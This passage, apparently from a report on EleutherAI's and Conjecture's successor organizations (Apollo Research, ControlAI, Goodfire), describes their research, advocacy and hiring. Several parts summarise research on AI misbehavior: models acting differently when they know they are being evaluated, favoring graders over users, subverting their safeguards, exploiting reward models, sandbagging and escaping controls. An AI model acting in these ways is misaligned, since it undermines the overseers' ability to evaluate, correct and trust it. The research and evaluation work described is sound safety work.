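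In later joint work, Apollo and OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated and overseen. They also found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over what users ask for. By September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gave three reasons why outsiders learn too little from examining a finished model shortly before its release: models' awareness of being tested, the possibility that a model does harm inside the company long before then, and the fact that safety depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover.

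These results support the argument Apollo made at its founding. Behavioral tests alone cannot separate r from q, so an evaluator also needs evidence from the model's written reasoning or its activations about how it interpreted the situation.

### Sharkey's move to Goodfire

Sharkey, who connected Apollo most closely to Conjecture, no longer works at Apollo. Sharkey was still there in January 2025, when the interpretability team published its method for splitting up a model's weights, but has since become a principal investigator at the interpretability company Goodfire and leads a team that works on that method and its successors. Sharkey has worked on breaking networks into parts that people can understand, first at Conjecture, then at Apollo and now at Goodfire.

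Goodfire also persuaded investors to back a business based on interpretability tools, something Conjecture had considered doing. Goodfire's *Our Series B* announced $150 million in new investment at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information reported that OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

### Apollo inside OpenAI

Apollo had wanted since 2023 to examine AI companies' models from within, and in November 2026 it got a limited chance. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to work inside the company. Apollo would send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own safeguards or those of its successors,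 and assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone would be able to detect it.

Goodfire would analyze the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The two kinds of work that Apollo had meant to combine are now partly split between two organizations, both of which assess OpenAI's models at its invitation.

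Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz was glad that the assessments were happening but thought they fell well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

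Within three weeks Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the access the company intended to give at first, and was disappointed that Apollo had gone public during the talks. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo and judged the access too limited to assess the four claims. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

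If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right. Records from one part of one model's training could help with the first claim, but only for that model, and they would show little about what models do when staff use them. Chen's reply leaves open the possibility that OpenAI will widen the access later, and the talks were continuing in early December. OpenAI has argued that outside groups like Apollo make government-led oversight less necessary, so it has a good deal to lose if those groups report that they could not do the job. Apollo's right to explain its limits in public may be the most valuable part of the agreement.

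### How did ControlAI begin?

ControlAI has a simpler history, and its connection to Conjecture is not in doubt, because its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, had worked there. According to ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the organization formed in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2023, Miotti posted an essay called "AGI in sight: our look at the game board", which the EA Forum lists among posts about Conjecture. A draft Wikipedia article gives Miotti's job at Conjecture as head of strategy and governance, but a draft is a weak source for the exact title.

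Connor Leahy was probably an adviser to ControlAI until 2026, though people sometimes describe Leahy as a co-founder. ControlAI's *About Us* names only Miotti as founder. Leahy is not on its nine-person staff list, but the list probably predates Leahy's move there. It does include Adam Shimi, who had run Conjecture's program for outside researchers.

"Adviser" may understate how closely the two groups worked together. When a critic accused ControlAI's leaders of hiding their views, Miotti answered with a list of examples of "us" speaking about human extinction. The list includes Leahy's speech to the House of Lords in September 2023, before ControlAI existed, and *The Compendium*, a guide to the dangers of superintelligence that Miotti wrote with Leahy and Gabriel Alfour in 2024. It also includes the testimony that Leahy and Alfour gave to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in December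 2025, when Leahy was still running Conjecture.

The groups also shared a political aim. In June 2023, Conjecture's leaders told their anonymous critics that people who wanted to stop the race to superintelligence should push for a ban. Four months later, ControlAI was campaigning against that race.

ControlAI's first campaign was against responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies say what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. ControlAI argued that these policies sounded cautious but would let companies keep building more powerful models without real limits. It takes credit for keeping an endorsement of scaling out of the summit's final statement. This claim is hard to check, because many governments negotiated the text and nobody knows what it would have contained without the campaign.

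By May 2024, Apollo's evaluation team was working on such a policy for deceptive models. So two groups with roots in the same company disagreed about whether outsiders should help AI companies improve these policies or try to stop governments from endorsing them.

ControlAI is financed differently from Conjecture. It is a nonprofit in the UK, and in the US it is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby more freely than an ordinary charity. The German Bundestag's lobby register lists donations as ControlAI's main source of funding for 2025.

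### What does it want governments to do?

ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. It argues that such AI could arrive before 2030, that nobody knows how to control it, and that it could cause human extinction no matter who builds it. If the last point is right, a ban in one country is not enough, because a developer elsewhere could still cause extinction.

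Miotti set out a fuller plan in *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, with three phases called Safety, Stability and Flourishing. According to the notes to a podcast episode, *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, the last phase includes very powerful AI. Before then, researchers would have to develop a science of measuring intelligence and ways to engineer AI that is safe by design. This resembles Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation, which was also meant to produce systems whose limits people could know in advance. But Conjecture would build its systems while competing with other developers, whereas Miotti's plan would stop the competition first.

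Miotti expects that even under a ban, powerful AI would still exist and disrupt society, and governments would have to keep updating the rules and the institutions that enforce them as technology improved. ControlAI leaves open whether anyone should eventually build superintelligence under better institutions.

### One lawmaker at a time

ControlAI mainly works by explaining the risk to individual legislators, most of whom, it says, have never heard of superintelligence. It asks those it convinces to support its campaign publicly, and helps members of the public write to their representatives. According to its *Superintelligent AI*, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024.

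By August 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers, roughly a tenth of Parliament, supported the campaign, along with more than 30 in Canada. The British supporters come from both houses and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the MPs Anneliese Dodds and John Whittingdale. That is a lot of support for a small group that began with none in Parliament. But backing a statement commits a lawmaker to much less than voting for a law that would restrict a large industry.

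Miotti thinks the method will keep working as ControlAI grows. The first staff who briefed lawmakers had no political connections and little or no policy experience, so the results did not depend on rare talent. New staff get a presentation that the team revises every week based on its meetings, and they can point to the lawmakers who have already signed. When ControlAI started in Canada, Germany and the US, it could tell people there that dozens of British lawmakers took the risk seriously.

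This is plausible, but growth could also get harder. The first lawmakers to sign may have been the easiest to persuade, and opponents have more reason to organize against a campaign that is succeeding. Miotti expects AI companies to lobby harder whether or not ControlAI grows, and cites reports that lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. He has proposed a budget of $50 million a year for preventing extinction.

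### Leahy in Washington

Leahy moved to the United States after Conjecture closed and now leads ControlAI's US work from Washington. In April 2026, Leahy testified about extinction risk to a Canadian Senate committee.

The idea of a ban has since reached Congress. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places the bill among wider calls, from industry as well as government, to pause the most advanced AI development. ControlAI has drafted bills for the US and the UK, but that doesn't show it was involved in this one. So many others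 are demanding limits at the same time that it would be hard to say how much difference ControlAI made.

### What do critics say?

The harshest criticism comes from other people who worry about AI. In an online discussion, one wrote that ControlAI's leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had deliberately blurred the line between extinction risk and other concerns. Miotti replied that Habryka, a critic in the discussion, had been making vague accusations for years, and asked for specific examples with sources.

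Miotti's list of speeches and articles is a good answer to part of the charge. ControlAI's leaders have talked about extinction openly and often since 2023, and the warning is at the top of the group's home page, so a lawmaker who supports the current campaign is unlikely to miss it. The earlier campaigns are easier to criticize. ControlAI once used its website to call for controls on deepfakes, scaling and AI in general, and someone who signed up to fight deepfakes might not have known that the organizers' main worry was human extinction. A group can care about both, so that would not make the deepfake campaign dishonest, but it would help explain why a critic might feel that ControlAI had blurred the two.

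Another reader worried that a coalition strong enough to ban superintelligence could include people who dislike technology in general, and that they might go on to ban other things. Miotti agreed that this could happen and would be bad, though better than extinction. ControlAI tries to reduce the danger by limiting its message to superintelligence.

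## Where did EleutherAI's members go?

Thirty people wrote EleutherAI's papers on the Pile, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia. Of the 13 whose later jobs are known, five were still at EleutherAI, three had joined AI companies, three worked on AI safety at nonprofits or in government, and two were at universities. The other 17 were not checked, so these numbers can't show what most of the 30 did. All three founders went on to work on AI safety, but many other members left for image generation, biology or commercial software. EleutherAI probably changed some careers a great deal, though several of its best-known members were already building or studying AI when they joined.

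### Thirty authors

The Pile paper has 12 authors, the GPT-NeoX-20B paper 17 and the Pythia paper 13. The table counts each person once, under the latest position listed by an employer, a paper or the person's own website. A year in the table means the information may be out of date.

| Latest known post | Number | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 5 | Stella Biderman, Quentin Anthony, Mohammad Aflah Khan, Aviya Skowron, Kyle O'Brien (2025) |
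| AI company | 3 | Leo Gao (OpenAI, 2025), Ben Wang (OpenAI, 2022), Hailey Schoelkopf (Anthropic, 2025) |
| Safety nonprofit | 2 | Connor Leahy (ControlAI), Charles Foster (METR) |
| Government | 1 | Sid Black (UK AI Security Institute) |
| University | 2 | Herbie Bradley (Cambridge), Oskar van der Wal (Amsterdam, 2025) |
| Start-up | 0 | |
| Not checked | 17 | Laurence Golding, Eric Hallahan, Horace He, Travis Hoppe, Kyle McDonell, Noa Nabeshima, Jason Phang, Michael Pieler, USVSN Sai Prashanth, Shawn Presser, Shivanshu Purohit, Edward Raff, Laria Reynolds, Lintang Sutawika, Anish Thite, Jonathan Tow, Samuel Weinbach |

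Because 17 of the 30 people remain unchecked, the number who went to AI companies could be between 3 and 20. The same range applies to safety jobs in nonprofits and government. The 13 who were checked are not a random sample, since people are easier to trace if their employer has a public staff page.

The table also omits earlier moves. It lists no one at a start-up, but Leahy and Black founded Conjecture. Bradley worked for the British government before concentrating on a doctorate.

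A census of papers includes only members who stayed long enough to finish one. It misses the many volunteers who drifted away, as well as people who did other work, such as Louis Castricato, who founded CarperAI, and most of those who built image generators.

The author lists give a rough idea of turnover. Seven of the 12 Pile authors were also on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, but only five of its 17 authors were on the Pythia paper a year later. Only Biderman is on all three. Pythia was a different kind of project and needed different people, but the drop fits what EleutherAI called an "exodus of former leaders" in 2022.

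### Leo Gao and the limits of reward models

Gao joined OpenAI in 2022 to continue his alignment research. He soon published a study of how RLHF goes wrong when a language model learns to exploit its reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured when this happens. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have been very expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, took the place of people. The experiment had four steps:

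1. The gold model chose the better answer in each of many pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those choices. They ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a language model to score well with a proxy.
4. They tracked how the answers scored with both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy's scores, the only measure the language model was trained on, kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose to a peak and then fell.

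The researchers found that they could describe the gold score with a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original one, so that d measures how far the model has moved. They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best. The other way was reinforcement learning. The gain in gold score, R, was approximately

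best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to the results. A larger α means faster improvement at first, and a larger β means the proxy's errors do more damage as the model moves away from its starting point.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are made up, but they show the shape of the curve:

| Distance d | Answers to choose from, n | Gain in gold score |
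|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, a developer gets three quarters of the possible benefit by choosing from six answers. Choosing from 22,000 is no better, and choosing from 24 million gives no benefit. The number of answers grows so fast because the divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which increases very slowly with n.

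Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer could estimate from small experiments how a larger reward model would behave. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar gain.

In these experiments, RLHF's usual penalty for moving too far from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the model's gold score at a given distance from the original.

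The gold model made the experiment affordable, but it is also the study's main weakness. It was a neural network much like the proxies, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. A person might dislike answers that both the gold model and a proxy scored highly, and the peak could then come sooner.

### Models with most of their connections removed

Gao later worked on interpretability at OpenAI. He scaled up sparse autoencoders, which untangle a trained model's activations, and then tried to train models that were less tangled to begin with.

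Each neuron in an ordinary language model is connected to thousands of others, so tracing one calculation soon means tracing many more. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models in which almost all the weights were zero. They then chose simple tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

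One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with. The circuit for this is short enough to describe:

1. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head looks back for the opening mark and copies its type.
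3. The model predicts the matching mark.

The researchers checked this account by deleting parts of the model. It could still do the task with only the circuit, but failed when they removed the circuit and kept everything else. That is stronger evidence than a plausible label for a neuron, which may describe something the model doesn't use.

A sparse model needs far more computing power than an ordinary model of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a commercial chatbot this way. The team also tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training small networks to translate between their activations. If that works on larger models, researchers could study a sparse model to understand an ordinary one. For now, the method explains simple behavior in small models very well, but it is uncertain how well it will work on larger models or more complex behavior.

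### From Discord to government

Sid Black co-founded EleutherAI and Conjecture, then joined the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Sid Black*, a profile from the mentoring program MATS, Black's work at the institute included building tests of how well AI agents can act on their own, and Black was also interested in tests that use a model's internals.

Black has returned to interpretability as part of the institute's Model Transparency team, as posts on the forum LessWrong show. One presents vLLM-Lens, an add-on for vLLM, a program that runs language models quickly. The add-on lets researchers read or change a model's activations while it generates text. On one GPU it was 8 to 44 times faster than the existing alternatives, although a planned version of a rival tool matches its speed. Another post, written with Satvik Golechha and Joseph Bloom, follows up Anthropic's research on emergent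 misalignment, in which a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks starts to misbehave in other ways.

A third project tested whether models that know more about their own abilities are better at acquiring resources, escaping controls or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). These projects combine Black's earlier work running large models at EleutherAI and examining their internals at Conjecture.

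Herbie Bradley was a researcher at EleutherAI and CarperAI in 2022 and 2023, and supervised volunteers on OpenELM, software that combines language models with evolutionary algorithms to generate varied training data. In summer 2023 Bradley joined the government group that became the AI Security Institute and, according to Bradley's website, helped build its team, organize the Bletchley summit and develop tests for the most advanced models. Bradley left in October 2024, and has since advised governments, think tanks and start-ups while finishing a doctorate at Cambridge. In an interview with Bektimirova in *The Codemakers*, Bradley discussed what the institute can teach about making governments more capable.

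Two EleutherAI authors worked for the same small British government institute. It needed people who had trained and tested large language models, which few people outside AI companies had done by 2023.

### Charles Foster and Hailey Schoelkopf

Charles Foster, who co-wrote the Pile paper, works on policy at METR. Foster studied music cognition as a graduate student and made experimental instruments for virtual reality, according to METR's page on *Charles Foster*. Foster then led an AI team at Finetune, which made educational testing products, and contributed to EleutherAI outside work. Foster also had an AI job and an unusual background, so EleutherAI was probably not the only way into METR.

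Hailey Schoelkopf was studying computer science and mathematics at Yale when EleutherAI hired her as a research scientist in September 2022. She co-led the Pythia project and trained its models on up to 256 processors at a time, according to her résumé (Schoelkopf, 2024). She also ran much of the training for Llemma, a language model for mathematics, and was one of the two main maintainers of the Evaluation Harness, EleutherAI's software for testing models. By 2025 she was at Anthropic, though her paper with van der Wal and colleagues doesn't describe her work there.

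Not everyone who joined an AI company did so to work on safety. Ben Wang, who had released GPT-J, went to OpenAI in 2022 to do research on language models. Wang's skills would have been useful for making models more capable, which some people at EleutherAI worried about.

### Images, proteins and medicine

Some of the most successful groups on EleutherAI's server had little to do with language models or safety. In July 2021, OpenAI published image generators that could make pictures only of certain kinds of objects. Six days later, a member combined them with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, which let them illustrate almost any text. Artists and researchers could use the result without paying to train their own model.

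Stability AI later hired most of the members with experience in image research, which gradually moved off the server. On its current website, EleutherAI lists Stability AI's Stable Diffusion among the projects its community "seeded or contributed to".

Other members and groups went into different fields:

| Organization | Field | Connection to EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioML | Biology | Grew out of a channel for reproducing AlphaFold2 |
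| MedARC | Medicine | Founded by Tanishq Abraham, who left EleutherAI |
| Anlatan | Writing software | Used EleutherAI's models, and shared contributors with it |
| LAION | Image datasets | A similar open group that became prominent in the same period |

OpenBioML began in January 2021, when Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide started to reproduce AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Their channel attracted biologists and chemists as well as programmers, and within six months it had grown enough to need its own server. MedARC applies large language models and other recent AI methods to medicine.

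LAION is the weakest example of an EleutherAI offshoot, and it is safer to call it a related group. In its 2023 announcement, EleutherAI credited LAION with two huge image datasets and with supporting DALL-E Mini, a popular image generator, but did not say that EleutherAI members had founded LAION.

A list of safety jobs would leave out careers like Wes Brown's. Brown, who had helped with the hardware for GPT-NeoX-20B, also worked on Anlatan's writing program, NovelAI. Brown then designed and built much of goose.ai, a service from Anlatan and CoreWeave that let customers pay to use GPT-NeoX-20B. Brown called this "a very interesting career shift" into machine learning infrastructure.

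EleutherAI said that three groups had left to start organizations by early 2023. Only Conjecture was founded for alignment research. CarperAI mainly worked on giving more people access to RLHF, and MedARC worked on medicine. By then Conjecture had 18 full-time staff, and CarperAI had 13 along with more than 40 volunteers.

### Did EleutherAI train these people?

EleutherAI may have turned its members into researchers, or it may have attracted people who would have become researchers anyway.

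The evidence that EleutherAI trained its members comes mainly from what members such as Shivanshu Purohit, Leahy and Brown said about themselves. They had good reason to praise EleutherAI, but their accounts are specific, and the dates of Eric Hallahan's papers confirm that he rose quickly from reader to lead author.

There is also good evidence that many members were already on their way to careers in AI research. Leahy had built a version of GPT-2 before EleutherAI existed. In 2021 Horace He worked as an AI researcher and Jason Phang was a doctoral student at New York University. The Pythia paper has 13 authors, eight of whom listed another institution, including Yale, Cambridge, Stability AI and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton (Biderman and colleagues). Even Schoelkopf, who rose quickly, came to EleutherAI through BigScience.

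The timing makes EleutherAI's effect look larger than it was. AI companies grew enormously after 2020, and the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Many programmers interested in language models would have found work in the field during those years even if they had never joined EleutherAI's Discord server.

EleutherAI could also have helped people get hired without teaching them much. A volunteer who had debugged a 20-billion-parameter model in public could show an employer the code, the paper and months of discussion. For someone with no research degree, that record may have mattered as much as any new skill. Members who moved to a company could also recommend friends who were still at EleutherAI.

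Foster and the founders would probably have worked on AI anyway, while Hallahan, Purohit and Brown seem to have gained much more from the server. EleutherAI mostly helped the founders find colleagues and computing power.

A comparison group would help settle the question. The members' accounts come from people who joined and stayed, so they can't show what similar people did without EleutherAI. Researchers could compare people who joined the server at the same time with the same skills, but whose first projects either succeeded or collapsed for reasons outside their control, such as a GPU shortage.

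The summer program offers a cleaner test, because the 2025 application review was chaotic and chance probably decided many of the close cases. Someone could follow the applicants who were narrowly accepted and those who were narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group were doing AI research three years later.

Suppose 40 percent of the applicants who got in became researchers, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't. The program would then account for about 10 percentage points, and the other 30 percent would probably have become researchers anyway. But with 100 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. EleutherAI would have to combine several years of applicants, and the result would apply to a mentored program rather than to the open server of 2020.

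## Did EleutherAI's working habits carry over to its successors?

EleutherAI's successors kept only some of its habits. CarperAI kept releasing code and replicating companies' experiments. Conjecture, Apollo Research and ControlAI stayed open to people without the usual credentials and talked freely about AI catastrophe, but Conjecture and Apollo stopped working in public, EleutherAI's best-known habit. Leahy's explanation of why Conjecture chose secrecy is the clearest case of a former member citing EleutherAI as the reason for a habit. The habits that survived were also common on AI safety forums and in open-source software, so they may not have come from EleutherAI.

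| Habit | EleutherAI | CarperAI | Conjecture | Apollo Research | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in public | Public by default | Unclear, though it began as a lab inside EleutherAI | Reversed: private by default | Reversed: new projects start as secret | Changed: publishes results and lessons |
| Releasing code and models | Code, data and weights | Kept: trlX, and part of StableVicuna | Changed: models only case by case | Changed: research it considers safe | Has no models |
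| Reproducing results | Rebuilt models like GPT-3 | Kept: repeated OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments | Mostly dropped in favor of new ideas | Changed: checks companies' models and methods | Does no such research |
| Hiring without credentials | Anyone could join in | Unclear, but had over 40 volunteers | Kept: took forum posts as applications | Kept: welcomes self-taught applicants | Kept: requires no background in AI or policy |
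| Extreme risk as an ordinary topic | Alignment channels and a reading group | Not its focus | Kept: its reason for existing | Kept: its main concern | Kept: its main message |

### Where Apollo's secrecy came from

Leahy said Conjecture was secretive partly because dangerous ideas had been hard to contain on EleutherAI's open server. EleutherAI influenced Conjecture here as an example of what to avoid. According to EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet*, Conjecture kept one public space, a Discord server called Lemma, where it tested its tools and products.

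Apollo Research seems to have taken its infohazard policy from Conjecture. In November 2022, Leahy and colleagues knew of only one other organization with a policy like Conjecture's, and that organization had not published it. Apollo published its own policy soon after its launch in 2023, with the same three levels (public, private and secret). It based the policy partly on "our own experiences with infohazard policies in practice", much of which its staff had probably gained elsewhere, since Apollo was new. Dan Braun, who had co-written Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders, drafted the policy with Marius Hobbhahn, and Lee Sharkey made suggestions.

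Apollo made every new project secret at first. Conjecture did this only for projects that might conceivably make AI more capable. But Apollo's release procedure was simpler, because the director decided after consulting whoever had proposed the project, without the outside approval that Conjecture required. Apollo also promised to actively try to publish whatever it considered safe.

The rules affected Apollo Research's first round of hiring. It would not describe its new approach to interpretability because of "potential infohazard concerns", and told applicants only that their daily work would resemble public projects such as sparse coding.

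Apollo also had a reason for secrecy unrelated to Conjecture or EleutherAI. It planned to test AI companies' models, and a leak could harm the company or give dangerous technology to the wrong people. It wanted everyone involved to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and it limited what its own staff could learn. A researcher running a test might see only "model 1" instead of the developer's name. Apollo was also willing to study a model's internals in isolated, permanently monitored rooms at the company.

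According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), new projects still start at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify the change. Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay, but its rules prohibit payment that depends on the result and any other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff can't take part in evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest.

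Beren Millidge, a researcher with links to both Conjecture and Apollo, at first supported strong secrecy but turned against it after seeing it in practice, as described in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). People often told Millidge that they had thought of something dangerous, when the idea had already been published and had produced mixed results. They had not searched the literature properly, and because they kept the idea secret, nobody could correct them. Having a dangerous idea also gave people status, whether or not it worked.

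Millidge would keep an idea secret only if it was little known, had no use for safety, and strong evidence showed that it made AI substantially more capable and worked on real systems at scale. Some readers replied that a whole field can depend on one compact idea, as with Claude Shannon's theory of information, so a single leak could matter a great deal. Millidge did not mention Conjecture or EleutherAI, and argued for openness on the grounds that science usually advances when many people build on one another's published work.

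ControlAI publishes a good deal about its methods. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* updates an earlier post written after half as many meetings. Other campaigners can use the advice, but they can't watch the work as it happens, as a newcomer on EleutherAI's server could.

### Code, models and repeated experiments

CarperAI is the clearest case of continuity, unsurprisingly, since it began as a lab inside EleutherAI. But its trlX library grew out of an attempt to repair someone else's library, which open-source programmers often do, so this habit may not have come from EleutherAI.

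Conjecture was more cautious about releasing models than EleutherAI. Leahy said in 2022 that it would not publish models by default, but might release some after consulting outside alignment researchers. It was also less interested in repeating other people's work. Leahy and colleagues judged interpretability research by whether it let people do something they could not do before, and looked for results that would make them say "woah, that really works".

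Apollo has released some of its research code, and Longterm Wiki lists public software for training sparse autoencoders, splitting up a model's weights, detecting deception and running an insider trading test. Apollo also checks companies' claims, as when it stress-tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training. Like EleutherAI's releases, these checks allow outside scrutiny, but Apollo depends on the companies for access, whereas anyone could download GPT-J and look for problems.

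### Getting a job without a degree

When Conjecture launched, it accepted posts on the Alignment Forum as job applications. It wanted people who had built and run large models or done interesting work on alignment theory, and its announcement didn't mention degrees.

In its 2025 job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo also required no formal background or industry experience and welcomed self-taught candidates. It did require research experience, a record of excellent scientific writing, strong programming skills and a thorough knowledge of how to steer language models. The selection process included a take-home test of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews, and the job paid £100,000 to £200,000.

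ControlAI asks for less knowledge of the subject. For *Exceptional Talent, Global*, it invites applications from people with no background in AI or policy, assuming that talented people can learn what they need on the job. But it looks for "a history of brilliance", such as founding a successful company, holding a very senior government post or winning a highly competitive contest. For a more ordinary job, *(UK) Creator Outreach Specialist*, which pays £60,000 to £80,000, it asks for strong written communication but no experience with technology or AI safety.

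These groups kept the idea that ability matters more than a degree, but changed how newcomers prove it. On EleutherAI's server, a stranger could take on a small unpaid task and learn by doing it. Apollo's applicants need the skills before they arrive, and ControlAI's most senior recruits need a record of success in other work. Neither Apollo nor ControlAI appears to have credited EleutherAI with its hiring policy. EleutherAI has also become stricter and now asks learners mainly to observe.

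### Talking about extinction

EleutherAI's members discussed alignment routinely, and Phang and colleagues wrote that they had turned discussions on the server into a series of blog posts on the subject. Conjecture came to judge all its work against the risk of catastrophe. Leahy and colleagues wrote, "When measured against p(Doom), our efforts haven't cut it," using a common shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

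Apollo tells applicants that it is mainly concerned with loss of control, meaning danger from the model itself and not from people who misuse it. ControlAI took the subject to politicians, and described its meetings with lawmakers in 2025 as informing them "without mincing words". In its recruiting, it also says it consulted on the first bill in Congress to ban "runaway machine intelligence", probably the one Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026. CarperAI is the exception, since it concentrated on learning from people's preferences.

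Leahy had already kept a copy of GPT-2 private on safety grounds in 2019, so Leahy probably did not learn this concern at EleutherAI.

### Forums, London, funders and ChatGPT

The forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum probably explain more of these shared habits than EleutherAI does. People there discussed extinction and infohazards long before 2020, and a writer could earn a reputation through posts alone. Conjecture chose the Alignment Forum as its main outlet and recruited from it. It thanked eight outsiders for comments on its secrecy rules, including Leo Gao of EleutherAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already kept some research secret, even between colleagues. EleutherAI's members also used these forums, so some of the forums' influence may have reached Conjecture through EleutherAI.

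Conjecture, Apollo and ControlAI were also all based in London. By November 2022 Conjecture was handling the finances of two training programs for alignment researchers, ARENA and a London group of what is now MATS. In 2025 Apollo's office was in the same building as the London Initiative for Safe AI. Working near each other makes it easier for people to change jobs and for organizations to borrow rules, which may have helped Apollo adopt Conjecture's levels of secrecy. But a shared location can't explain what these groups have in common with EleutherAI, whose volunteers worked online from around the world.

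Funders had some effect on what the groups published. Conjecture published less often because it spent months polishing research, partly to attract money. Open Philanthropy recommended Apollo Research's startup grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, and also recommended $2,178,700 for general support. This gave Apollo a financial reason to study extreme risks, but its founders had chosen the subject before the first grant. Apollo told applicants in late 2025 that "we choose our own research agenda and what we publish". Control over publication is harder to maintain when a company controls access to its models, as OpenAI does under the 2026 agreement.

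ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, too late to explain Conjecture's early choices. The company had chosen secrecy in April, and a week before ChatGPT's release, Leahy and colleagues announced that they would publish unfinished work sooner. They were also working directly on coordination, meaning efforts to get AI groups to act together on safety, which they had dismissed as unrealistic when they founded the company. ChatGPT more plausibly explains why ControlAI found politicians willing to listen a year later.

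### Openness without EleutherAI

People worked in public before EleutherAI did. Phang and colleagues compared EleutherAI's way of working to the development of the Linux operating system, in which people discuss bugs and new features openly. Researchers who never belonged to EleutherAI could borrow from the same tradition.

Marin, a project at Stanford University, is a useful comparison. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares both the finished model and how its developers build it. Marin publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time, and invites anyone to help coordinate research on its Discord server. According to Marin, its members record all their experiments as issues on GitHub, where programmers usually report bugs.

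Marin shares EleutherAI's habits of working in public, releasing its work and welcoming newcomers, though it came out of a university research center. Its founders very likely knew of EleutherAI, which began about five years earlier, and may have learned from it. But the reasons Marin gives are open science and open-source software, which it could have drawn on even if EleutherAI had never existed.

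### Did other Discord labs copy the model?

In early 2023 EleutherAI called itself a "template" for new organizations. The best evidence for this is the groups its own members started. OpenBioML moved its protein project from an EleutherAI channel to a separate server, and other members set up communities around single projects, such as the language model RWKV.

MedARC kept the public Discord server and added more management. At EleutherAI, members could begin a project and look for volunteers. MedARC asks people to fill in a proposal and email it to its founder, Tanishq Abraham. It has a separate form for projects that take less than three months and fewer than 50 GPUs.

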